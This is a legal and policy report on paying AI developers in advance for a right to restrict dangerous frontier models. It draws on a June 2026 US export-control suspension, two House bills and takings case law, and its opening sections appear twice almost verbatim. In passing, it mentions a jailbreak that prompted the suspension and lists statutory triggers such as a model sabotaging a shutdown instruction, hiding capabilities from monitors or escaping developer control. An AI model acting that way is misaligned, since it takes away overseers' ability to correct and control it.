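# Paying AI Developers in Advance for the Right to Restrict Dangerous Frontier Models

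## What it would mean to pay in advance for a right to restrict

Advance compensation for restricting AI is an arrangement between a government and a developer of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The government pays the developer, or binds itself to pay on fixed terms, before anyone knows whether it will have to restrict a model. In exchange, the government gets a right to restrict, which is the power to suspend or limit a model's development, its use inside the company or its release to customers. Lawyers and economists call this ex ante compensation. Under the alternative, ex post compensation, the government restricts the model before a court or legislature decides whether to compensate the developer.

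Governments often restrict products and usually pay nothing for it. A car maker bears the cost of its own recall, and few people find that unfair. Frontier models are a harder case because a government may have to act on thin evidence, so some of the models it suspends will turn out to have been harmless, and because it often depends on the developer to learn what a model can do. These points don't settle whether the government should pay, but they make the question worth asking even for people who think a dangerous model should simply be shut off. Since June 2026, there has also been an actual suspension to consider.

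### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available only to a smaller group of customers. Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive, an order under the laws that govern what Americans may send or disclose to foreigners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national from both models, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign staff. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg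 Traurig, says the firm knew of no earlier case in which the US had applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

The evidence was in dispute from the first evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it maintained that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government has not made its case publicly, so outsiders have only Anthropic's description of the danger.

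The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The restriction that took effect was therefore much wider than the one the government ordered. Anyone drafting a clause that promises to cover losses from a restriction would have to decide whether the government owes for the foreign customers it named or for all the customers the developer had to drop to comply.

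The suspension lasted 18 days. In its last week the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that as the dispute ended, Anthropic offered to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Bove mentions no payment from the government to Anthropic.

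Anthropic did not ask for one either in its statement of 12 June. It objected to the procedure. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it did so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but denied that the directive met that description.

The one lawsuit that drew notice came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for attorneys. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. It sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and argued that the directive went beyond what export control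 law allows. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and to bar the government from enforcing it in the meantime. Neither outlet reports a claim for money.

A plaintiff who wants an American court to temporarily block a government order has to show harm that money could not repair later. Legion pleaded such harm, arguing that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact." If Legion was right, compensation paid two years later would have been a poor remedy for a small company in a fast-moving market. But the argument was also self-interested, since Legion needed it to get its injunction.

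Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers recount in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The courts so never ruled on whether the directive was lawful or whether Anthropic or its customers deserved compensation for the 18 days. The published accounts don't rule out that Anthropic or another customer asked for money in private.

### A right that someone pays for and may never use

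A town on a river could save its centre in a bad flood by opening a gate and letting the water onto a farmer's field just upstream, which would ruin the crop. The town offers the farmer $2,000 a year for ten years for the right to open the gate, plus $30,000 each time it does. If the river stays low for all ten years, the town pays the farmer $20,000 and the farmer loses nothing. The town's spending was still reasonable, as it is reasonable to insure a house that never burns down, because for ten years the town knew that it could open the gate at once and how much that would cost.

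Economists call this kind of right an option. The holder may do a certain thing on terms both sides agreed beforehand, but never has to. The price of holding the option is the premium, here $2,000 a year. Using the option is called exercising it, and a payment like the $30,000 is called an exercise payment in the proposal this report covers.

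## What it would mean to pay in advance for a right to restrict

Advance compensation for restricting AI is an arrangement between a government and a developer of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. The government pays the developer, or binds itself to pay on fixed terms, before anyone knows whether it will have to restrict a model. In exchange, it gets a right to restrict, which is the power to suspend or limit a model's development, its use inside the company or its release to customers. Lawyers and economists call this arrangement ex ante compensation. Under ex post compensation, the alternative, the government restricts first, and a court or legislature decides afterwards whether the developer gets anything.

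Governments regularly restrict products and usually pay nothing for doing so. A car maker bears the cost of its own recall, and few people find that unfair. The question is harder for frontier models because a government may have to act on thin evidence, so some of the models it suspends may turn out to have been harmless. It also often depends on the developer to learn what a model can do. Neither point settles whether the government should pay, but since June 2026 there has been an actual suspension to consider.

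### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards meant to prevent uses such as cyberattacks. Mythos 5 ran without some of those safeguards and was available only to a smaller group of customers. Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive, an order under the laws that govern what Americans may send or disclose to foreigners. It required the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and its own foreign staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the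 law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The evidence was disputed from the first evening. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics. It believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already public, and it maintained that other available models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government did not explain its case publicly at the time, so the only detailed description of the danger came from Anthropic, which wanted access to its models restored.

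The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so the restriction that took effect was much wider than the one the government ordered. Anyone drafting a clause that covers losses from a restriction would have to decide whether the government owes for only the foreign customers it named or for all the customers the developer had to drop in order to comply.

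The suspension lasted 18 days. In its last full week the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic then committed to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Bove mentions no payment from the government to Anthropic.

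In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic did not ask for one either. It objected to the procedure. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it did so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said the directive did not meet that description.

Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for attorneys. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and argued that the directive went beyond what export control law allows. According to The Next Web's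 *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), it asked the court to set the directive aside and, in the meantime, to bar the government from enforcing it. Neither outlet reports a claim for money.

A plaintiff who wants an American court to freeze a government order while the case proceeds has to show harm that money could not repair later. Legion argued that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact." If Legion was right, compensation paid two years later would have been a poor remedy for a small company in a fast-moving market. But Legion needed this argument to get its injunction, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

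Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers recount in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether the directive was lawful or on whether Anthropic or its customers were owed anything for the 18 days. The published accounts leave open whether another customer, or Anthropic itself, asked for money in private.

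### A right that someone pays for and may never use

Suppose a river town could save its centre in a bad flood by opening a gate and letting the water onto a farmer's field just upstream, which would ruin the crop. The town agrees to pay the farmer $2,000 a year for ten years for the right to open the gate, plus $30,000 each time it does. If the river stays low for all ten years, the farmer collects $20,000 and loses nothing. Like a householder whose insured house never burns down, the town still gets something for its money, because throughout those years it knows that it can open the gate at once and what that would cost.

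Economists call this kind of right an option. The holder may do a certain thing on terms both sides fixed in advance, but doesn't have to. The price of holding the right is called the premium, here $2,000 a year. Using the right is called exercising it, and the $30,000 is the exercise payment.

The most familiar options are on shares. An investor pays $3 today for the right to buy a share at $100 at any time in the next year. If the share rises to $120, she uses the right and makes $17 after subtracting the $3. If it falls to $80 and stays there, she lets the right lapse and loses the $3. A right to restrict a model works similarly, but when the government exercises it, nobody runs the model and the government acquires no asset. The developer selling the right can also influence whether the government will ever need it, because the developer's safety work affects how dangerous its models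 are. This raises a worry about moral hazard, where a party takes less care because someone else bears its losses.

### Four arrangements

A developer could be in the farmer's place. If it earns $10 million a day in profit from one model and the government suspends that model for 18 days, the developer loses $180 million. (These figures are invented and are not based on Anthropic's accounts.) How much of that loss the developer bears depends on which of four arrangements is in force.

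If a government restricts a model without paying the developer, the developer bears the entire loss. It can still argue in court that the order was unlawful, but winning would only get its model back. According to the public record, this is how the June suspension worked.

With later compensation, the government restricts first, and a court or legislature then settles the sum, if any. The developer might recover $180 million, or $40 million, or nothing after four years of litigation. Neither side knows the amount on the day of the order, so the official who signs it cannot budget for the payment and the developer cannot borrow against it. This uncertainty does harm even if no order ever comes. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the summer of 2026, and Bove observed that the risk of the government switching off its models at will could hinder the sale.

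A promised exercise payment removes much of that uncertainty. The government commits in advance to a sum or a formula, say $6 million for each day of suspension, and in the example it pays $108 million. In a year without a suspension it pays nothing. The promise must be hard for the government to revoke. If the next administration or budget can cancel it, the developer is in roughly the same position as under later compensation, waiting for a decision about payment.

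A premium for a standing right is money the developer receives whether or not the right is used, say $15 million a year. If the right goes unused for five years, the developer has received $75 million and given up only its freedom to refuse a restriction. The contract may add an exercise payment, as the town's did. Without one, a developer would ask for a larger premium, because the premium alone would have to make the contract worth signing.

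In June the Commerce Department acted by letter, without a contract. A government that already has the legal power to restrict a model would be paying the premium for things that an order is bad at producing. The developer could agree in advance on the trigger (the finding or event that allows the government to use the right) and on who examines the evidence. It could build the means to cut off some users without cutting off all of them, which Anthropic lacked. It could also grant the right over models that no statute covers. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. A standing contract might have entitled the administration to require the withdrawal.

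A contract might not have prevented the dispute. The two sides disagreed in June about whether a narrow jailbreak was reason enough to recall a model, and under a contract they would have had the same disagreement about whether the trigger had occurred. Payment gives the developer less to lose in that disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

### Purchases, requisitions and research grants

A government could get control over a model by buying the company that made it, but it would then also take on the company's profits, staff and liabilities. A right to restrict leaves these with the developer, which can keep selling its model whenever the government is not intervening. Such a right would therefore probably cost far less, but it gives the government no say over what the developer builds next unless the contract provides for one.

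Requisition is compulsory government use or acquisition of private property, usually in war or emergency. A government that requisitions a model wants to run it, whereas one that restricts a model wants it off for at least some users and receives no service in return. The distinction can be unclear in practice. In late June, federal agencies and selected companies had Mythos 5 while the general public still had no access to Fable 5, and The Next Web notes that the National Security Agency had earlier kept using Mythos while the administration opposed wider civilian access. If a state keeps a model for itself and denies it to everyone else, the developer will say that it has lost the model to a competing user, and its claim to payment starts to resemble a claim for requisitioned goods.

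Research subsidies are easier to distinguish from payments for a right to restrict. A grant for safety research pays for work, and when the work is finished the government has no more power over the model than it had before. The developer can take the grant, do the research honestly and still release the model over official objections. Good research may make a suspension less likely, which is a strong reason to fund it, but it does not determine what happens if a suspension seems necessary.

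### What the bills in Congress would give a restricted developer

Six weeks after the directive, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would write a power to restrict into law. The more detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also take one of several forms, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone make a biological or cyber weapon.

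The Secretary could act quickly by issuing a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger left no time. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest. The developer may apply for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the application. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. To keep the restriction in place longer, the Secretary needs a final order with a written finding and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed for 90 more any number of times, but the Secretary must make a fresh finding on the facts each time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

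The entire 18-day suspension in June would have fitted inside one provisional order, with up to 27 days to spare. Under the bill, no court may review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on a claim that the statute itself is unconstitutional. Legion sued on the eleventh day, arguing that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. Against a provisional order, that argument would have been premature, and if the Secretary had never issued a final order, no court could have heard it. The bill also puts customers in general at a disadvantage, since only the developer gets a hearing and the right to apply for rescission.

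The bill does offer developers some protection against a government that skips the procedure. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An order outside it would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue for a declaration that the order is unlawful or an injunction against enforcing it. Neither remedy includes money, so a developer that won on day 18 would get its model back but bear the cost of the 18 days. The clause also applies only to restrictions that rest wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration could cite national security, as the June directive did, and argue that section 8 did not apply.

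The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) is a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown or a lesser step, but only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred. Such incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding a capability from its monitors, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct nobody intended. Incidents during structured testing do not count. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. A company that defied an order could face penalties of $20 million a day. The bill sets no time limit on an order.

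This bill probably would not have covered the June case. By Anthropic's description, the jailbreak exposed minor flaws, and such a jailbreak is hard to fit under any of the incidents the bill covers. The bill also applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and Fable 5 was three days old. Read literally, the revenue test exempts a new model when people know least about it, though the department could revise the definition by rule.

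The Kill Switch Act would also require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model, cut off users' access or suspend particular accounts. Developers would bear the expense of this readiness, which a government might otherwise buy with a premium.

Neither bill, as introduced, provides for paying a developer it restricts. That omission does not by itself rule out later compensation. The government would owe it if a court found the restriction to be a taking, meaning a government act for which the Fifth Amendment requires payment.

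Neither bill had left committee by late November 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the FRONTIER Act's referral to two House committees on 23 July and no later action. Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, but the text was still unpublished when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) appeared a week later. According to the article, the new version would keep state rules that protect people more than the federal ones do. The Kill Switch Act was still with the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the session ended.

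### The European Union's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act already contains a comparable power. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider does not comply, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 has no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's 45-day and 90-day limits. It covers only models that a company puts on the market, whereas an American order under section 8 could stop a training run or a model that only the developer's own staff use.

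Article 93 provides no payment to the provider either, but it leaves some room for bargaining. Before making a request, the Commission may open what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The provider has then agreed to limits on its own model, as it would in a contract for a standing right. But it agrees only after the Commission has become concerned, when it faces a possible recall and fine, and in exchange it gets an end to the proceedings.

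## Whether the US Constitution already requires payment

The Fifth Amendment provides that private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation". Neither bill in Congress would pay a developer it restricts, so an American developer that wanted money for a suspension would have to rely on that clause. It would sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States, and could appeal to the Federal Circuit. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a takings claim over an AI model, so the closest precedents are decisions about raisins, rifles, nuclear fuel and flooded houses. Judging by those, a developer would usually lose. It would have a strong case if the government took the model for its own use, and an arguable one if supposedly temporary orders lasted until nobody wanted the model.

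### What the developer owns

A court would first ask whether the developer has lost anything that counts as property. The obvious candidate is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright does not fit weights well because it requires a human author, and a mathematical process produces them. Few of the improvements behind a better model are specific enough to patent. Even a patent might not help, since the Federal Circuit held in 2006 that a patent owner has no constitutional claim when the government infringes. That leaves trade secret law, which protects valuable information for as long as its owner keeps it secret.

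Trade secrets count as property, as the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto gave test data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data when it considered competitors' products. The result depended on whether the law guaranteed secrecy when Monsanto submitted the data. It did between October 1972 and September 1978, so using data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted later, because it knew the agency might use the data and applied for registration anyway.

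The Court let the programme continue even for the protected years. Congress had set up an arbitration scheme to decide what a competitor owed the company whose data it relied on, and Monsanto had to go through arbitration before it could ask a court for more. Musser recommends a similar mechanism for AI statutes that force companies to reveal secrets. With one in place, a court is less likely to strike down the statute or question the arbitrator's figure. Compensation would still come after the loss, but the developer would know from the start who would decide the amount and how.

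The important difference from Monsanto's case is that a suspension reveals nothing. Anthropic's weights could stay as secret during the 18 days as they were before. Anthropic would be complaining that it could not earn money from the secret, and courts have been less receptive to that than to complaints about disclosure. The only decision striking down a whole statute for taking trade secrets, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, concerned a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. Musser also describes xAI's suit against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret. xAI has appealed.

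Customer contracts are property too, but courts usually deny compensation when the government makes a contract impossible to perform rather than taking it over. In *Chang v. United States*, petroleum engineers lost their contracts with a Libyan oil company when the President ordered sanctions. The Federal Circuit rejected their claim, partly because everyone knew that relations with Libya were getting worse when the engineers signed. A customer like Legion LegalTech, which claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, would face the same difficulty, and the order would affect it only indirectly, through the developer.

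If Congress required a licence to deploy a frontier model, the licence might also be property. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss this under due process, the constitutional rule that government must use fair procedures before it deprives anyone of property. They argue that a licence of unlimited duration gives its holder a lasting entitlement, while one that lapses unless the government renews it gives much less. They also expect courts to let the government end a licence without a prior hearing if a model poses an imminent danger. They don't address the takings question, except to warn that money already spent on a model may support a claim for compensation. The licence's terms would matter a good deal, because a developer that accepts a revocable licence would have trouble arguing later that revocation took something from it.

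### Taking a model and forbidding its use

The developer's position is strongest when the government takes the property itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers had to hand part of their crop to a government reserve meant to support prices. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking and that the same rule applies to movable goods as to land. The government had argued that the growers chose to enter the raisin market, but the Court answered that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for part of the crop.

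Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the federal government acquire half the stock of the major AI companies is therefore an easy case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* argues that seizing stock is confiscation, even if the government calls it a tax. It accepts that there are legitimate arguments for restricting dangerous uses of AI. If the government copied a developer's weights onto its own servers and ran them, the case would be close to the raisin reserve, but the government would acquire nothing by ordering the developer to switch the model off.

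A developer in that position could still argue that the order destroyed all of the model's value. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the state banned building on two beachfront lots that a man had bought for $975,000. The Court held that a rule removing all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, whatever the other circumstances. But it also said that owners of personal property, meaning everything other than land, should expect that a new regulation might make their property worthless, at least if they can profit from it only by selling it. Under *Horne*, personal property gets the same protection as land only when the government physically takes it. The question is not quite settled, because one of the two judges in the *Philip Morris* majority applied the *Lucas* rule to trade secrets, while the other thought it covered only land.

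*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) shows how much value an owner of goods can lose without payment. Federal law banned the sale of eagle feathers, including feathers in artefacts that traders had lawfully acquired before the ban. Although the traders lost the most profitable use of their stock, the Court found no taking because they could still keep the artefacts, give them away or charge people to see them. By the same reasoning, a developer that may not sell access to a model but may still run it internally has kept something of value. The FRONTIER Act would also allow orders against internal use, which would weaken that argument.

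An owner also has a weaker claim to payment when the restriction is temporary. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), a regional planning agency had banned building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a land-use plan. The landowners said they had lost all use of their land for that period. The Court refused to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property, since the land would recover its value when the ban ended. But it added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

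Courts would decide most AI cases under the balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), which applies when the government has neither taken possession of property nor destroyed all its value. In *Penn Central*, New York City had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it, and the owner lost. Courts weigh the rule's economic impact, how far it upsets the reasonable expectations on which the owner invested, and the character of the government's action. No formula sets the weight of each factor, and the Supreme Court has said little about the test in recent decades.

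Economic impact is measured as a share of the property's value, so it depends on what counts as the property. If a developer is worth $100 billion and a banned model accounts for $10 billion of that, the loss is total if the property is the model but 10 percent if it is the company. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), the Supreme Court asked what an owner would reasonably expect to be treated as a single holding. A developer that sells several models under one subscription would have trouble arguing that each is separate property. Even a very large loss is not always enough, since the Court accepted in *Lucas* that an owner who loses 95 percent of a property's value might recover nothing.

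Courts have decided most cases that resemble a model suspension by looking at the owner's expectations. In June 2026, Anthropic could have pointed out that export controls had no known earlier use against a particular model, but a developer that starts training a model now cannot make that argument. The Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that an owner who acquires property after a restriction passes does not automatically lose a takings claim. Notice of the restriction still counts against the claim, however. A statute like the FRONTIER Act would put every later developer on notice, which gives a government that wants to avoid paying a reason to legislate early.

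Judges have had the most difficulty with the character of the government's action. They are more suspicious of an action that resembles a seizure than of a rule that spreads burdens across an industry. An order that names one company and gives no specifics, which is how Anthropic described the June letter, would look worse on this factor than a published standard that every developer has to meet.

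### Danger, national security and closely regulated trades

The government would answer that nobody has a property right in endangering the public. The classic precedent is *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), which arose after Kansas banned making alcohol and left a brewery nearly useless. The Court said that forbidding uses which a valid law declares harmful "cannot, in any just sense, be deemed a taking". *Lucas* later narrowed this rule for land. When a regulation removes all economic use of land, the state must pay unless it shows that older principles of property or nuisance law already forbade the use, and a legislature's declaration that the use is harmful is not enough. *Mugler* is still a strong precedent for goods and businesses.

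The case that most resembles a stranded AI model began with a plant for recovering uranium and plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988) gives the winning side's account. Allied-General Nuclear Services got a permit to build the plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, in December 1970. A court decision the next year led to new environmental reviews, and the nuclear regulator let the company keep building "at their own risk". In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely postponed commercial plutonium recycling because foreign governments could use the plutonium for weapons. The regulator ended the licensing proceedings that December.

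Investors had by then spent more than $200 million. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but the company did not reopen its licence application. It sued for $500 million, according to the Claims Court's *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*. The Federal Circuit rejected the claim in 1988 for two independent reasons. First, nobody has a right to use property in a way that injures public safety if reasonable regulation forbids it. Second, the company had built its plant knowing that it would need an operating licence, which the regulator had to refuse if granting it would harm national security. Officials had encouraged the project but had never promised a licence. On the same day, the Federal Circuit also ruled against a company that had built an expensive fleet to carry spent fuel to Barnwell, in *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1988).

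The licensing law allowed the government to act on a reasonable worry that plutonium from Barnwell would reach a bomb-maker, without proving that it would. If the same standard applied to AI, a developer whose suspended model turned out to be harmless would still bear the loss. But a developer could point to two differences. Nuclear companies had needed federal licences since Congress first let them into the field in 1954, while no comparable law governed Fable 5. Regulators had also debated the plutonium risk in public for years before they stopped the Barnwell proceedings, but the June order came without a public explanation.

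*Allied-General* also shows where the exemption ends. The Justice Department acknowledged that the Atomic Energy Act requires the regulator to pay just compensation if it occupies or operates a private nuclear facility. Congress thus required the government to pay for running a plant, but not for refusing to license one.

Gun importers have fared no better than nuclear companies. The Claims Court's *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States* (1992) describes how, in March 1989, the federal firearms bureau reopened its earlier decision that certain semiautomatic rifles were suitable for sport. It suspended all permits to import the rifles and later revoked the permits. Mitchell Arms, which held four permits for rifles from Yugoslavia, claimed compensation and lost, both in the Claims Court and on appeal. In the Federal Circuit's *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States* (1993), the judges reasoned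 that a company cannot acquire the rights needed for compensation in a field which it enters voluntarily and which, "from the start, is subject to pervasive government control."

Three years later, in *B-West Imports, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Federal Circuit rejected a challenge by importers whose permits the government had revoked under arms control law. Small Arms Review, a trade magazine, notes that the court found nothing in the statute or regulations that made a permit irrevocable. These cases bear directly on export controls. A developer has a weak claim to lost foreign revenue if it needs the government's permission to serve customers abroad and the law lets the government withdraw that permission. It has a better claim to lost domestic revenue, since Anthropic cut off domestic customers only because it could not tell them apart from foreigners in time. But the government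 would reply that it had not ordered the wider shutdown.

The TikTok dispute raised a similar argument for a company with a far larger consumer business. An Act of April 2024 required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to sell the app or lose the American market. TikTok sued, arguing in part that this was an uncompensated taking. A ban would have wiped out nearly all the value of its American operation, so the economic factor favoured it. The long history of embargoes and import bans weighed against it, because a foreign-owned company ought to anticipate such measures. Another argument against the claim is that if total loss always required payment, the government would absurdly have to compensate dealers whenever it outlawed a new drug. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the takings claim in December 2024 because the Act let ByteDance sell the business instead of closing it.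 The Supreme Court upheld the Act the next month, but ruled only on the free speech question.

An American developer could distinguish its case on both points. It has no foreign parent to divest, and it could not escape a safety order by finding a buyer. It could also cite *Philip Morris*, where the court found that cigarette makers could reasonably expect their ingredient lists to stay secret even though the tobacco industry had been heavily regulated for decades. The court's test was whether companies should have foreseen the particular measure. That test weakens the developer's argument against temporary suspensions and sales bans, which are among the oldest measures governments use. Forced publication of its weights would be much harder to foresee.

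A recent decision about flooding in Houston shows that protecting public safety does not always excuse the government from paying. When Hurricane Harvey stalled over the city in 2017, two federal dams held back water to protect downtown and flooded private homes upstream. The government argued that people own land subject to its power to protect the public, and that the emergency excused it from paying. The Federal Circuit rejected both defences in December 2025. Its judgment is attached to the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2026), which the government filed with the Supreme Court.

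The government flooded the Houston homes to protect other owners, though the homes themselves were not the source of the danger. Kansas closed breweries because it thought beer harmed people. A developer suspended on weak evidence will compare itself to the homeowners, and the government will compare it to the brewers. The government's comparison is stronger as long as it can give a reasonable account of what the model might do. Flooding is also a physical invasion, which courts have long treated more severely than a ban on use.

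Compensation has been slow even for owners who won. In 2022 six owners in test cases won a total of $454,535 plus interest. The appeal court then set aside the awards for lost rent and displacement and sent the case back for another calculation. In July 2026, almost nine years after the storm, the Solicitor General asked for time until 4 September to decide whether to seek Supreme Court review. The government had deliberately chosen to compensate some owners later instead of buying their land in advance. When the Army engineers planned the Houston dams in the 1940s, they considered buying all the land that would flood in the largest storm they planned for. They bought only part of it because they expected to save more in interest than they would probably have to pay in damages.

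### When the order was itself unlawful

Legion argued that the June directive went further than export control law allows. An order's illegality can make a claim for compensation harder to win. The government owes compensation only for acts that count as its own, and there is an old argument that when an official acts without authority, the official, rather than the United States, has taken the property.

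The leading case concerns an order from the COVID-19 pandemic. In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords across the country from evicting many tenants who had stopped paying rent. Landlords sued for compensation in July 2021. A month later, the Supreme Court found the agency had almost certainly exceeded its powers, and the order ended. The government had defended the order as lawful for months, but it now argued that the order was unauthorised and so could not be a taking. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case.

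The Federal Circuit reversed that decision in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024). The majority held that an unlawful act can still be "authorized" for takings purposes if officials were doing their normal job and applying a statute in good faith. The CDC's job includes stopping the spread of disease, and Congress had extended the order by a month. An act is usually unauthorized if it falls outside the officials' normal duties or defies an explicit prohibition from Congress.

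The judges are divided on this. When the Federal Circuit declined to rehear *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025), Judge Dyk listed eight Supreme Court opinions, from 1903 to 1974, that he read as requiring actual legal authority. Judge Chen thought the majority was right but called Dyk's reading reasonable and asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025) reports that the government let its November deadline for an appeal pass, so the Supreme Court did not get to decide. Poist, writing for a landlords' trade association, says the court held that the moratorium was a taking. Marzulla Law, a firm that represents property owners, is more careful, pointing out that the court decided only that the landlords had stated a plausible claim, and that the case has gone back to the trial court.

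Under *Darby*, a developer could probably treat something like the June directive as the government's own act, even if Legion was right about the law. The Commerce Department administers export controls, and applying them to a new technology looks like a good-faith mistake at worst. But authorisation only lets the claim proceed. The landlords' claim was strong because the order forced them to house people they wanted to remove. A suspended developer keeps its power to exclude people, and the directive made Anthropic exclude more of them. So the developer's claim would again depend on the *Penn Central* factors.

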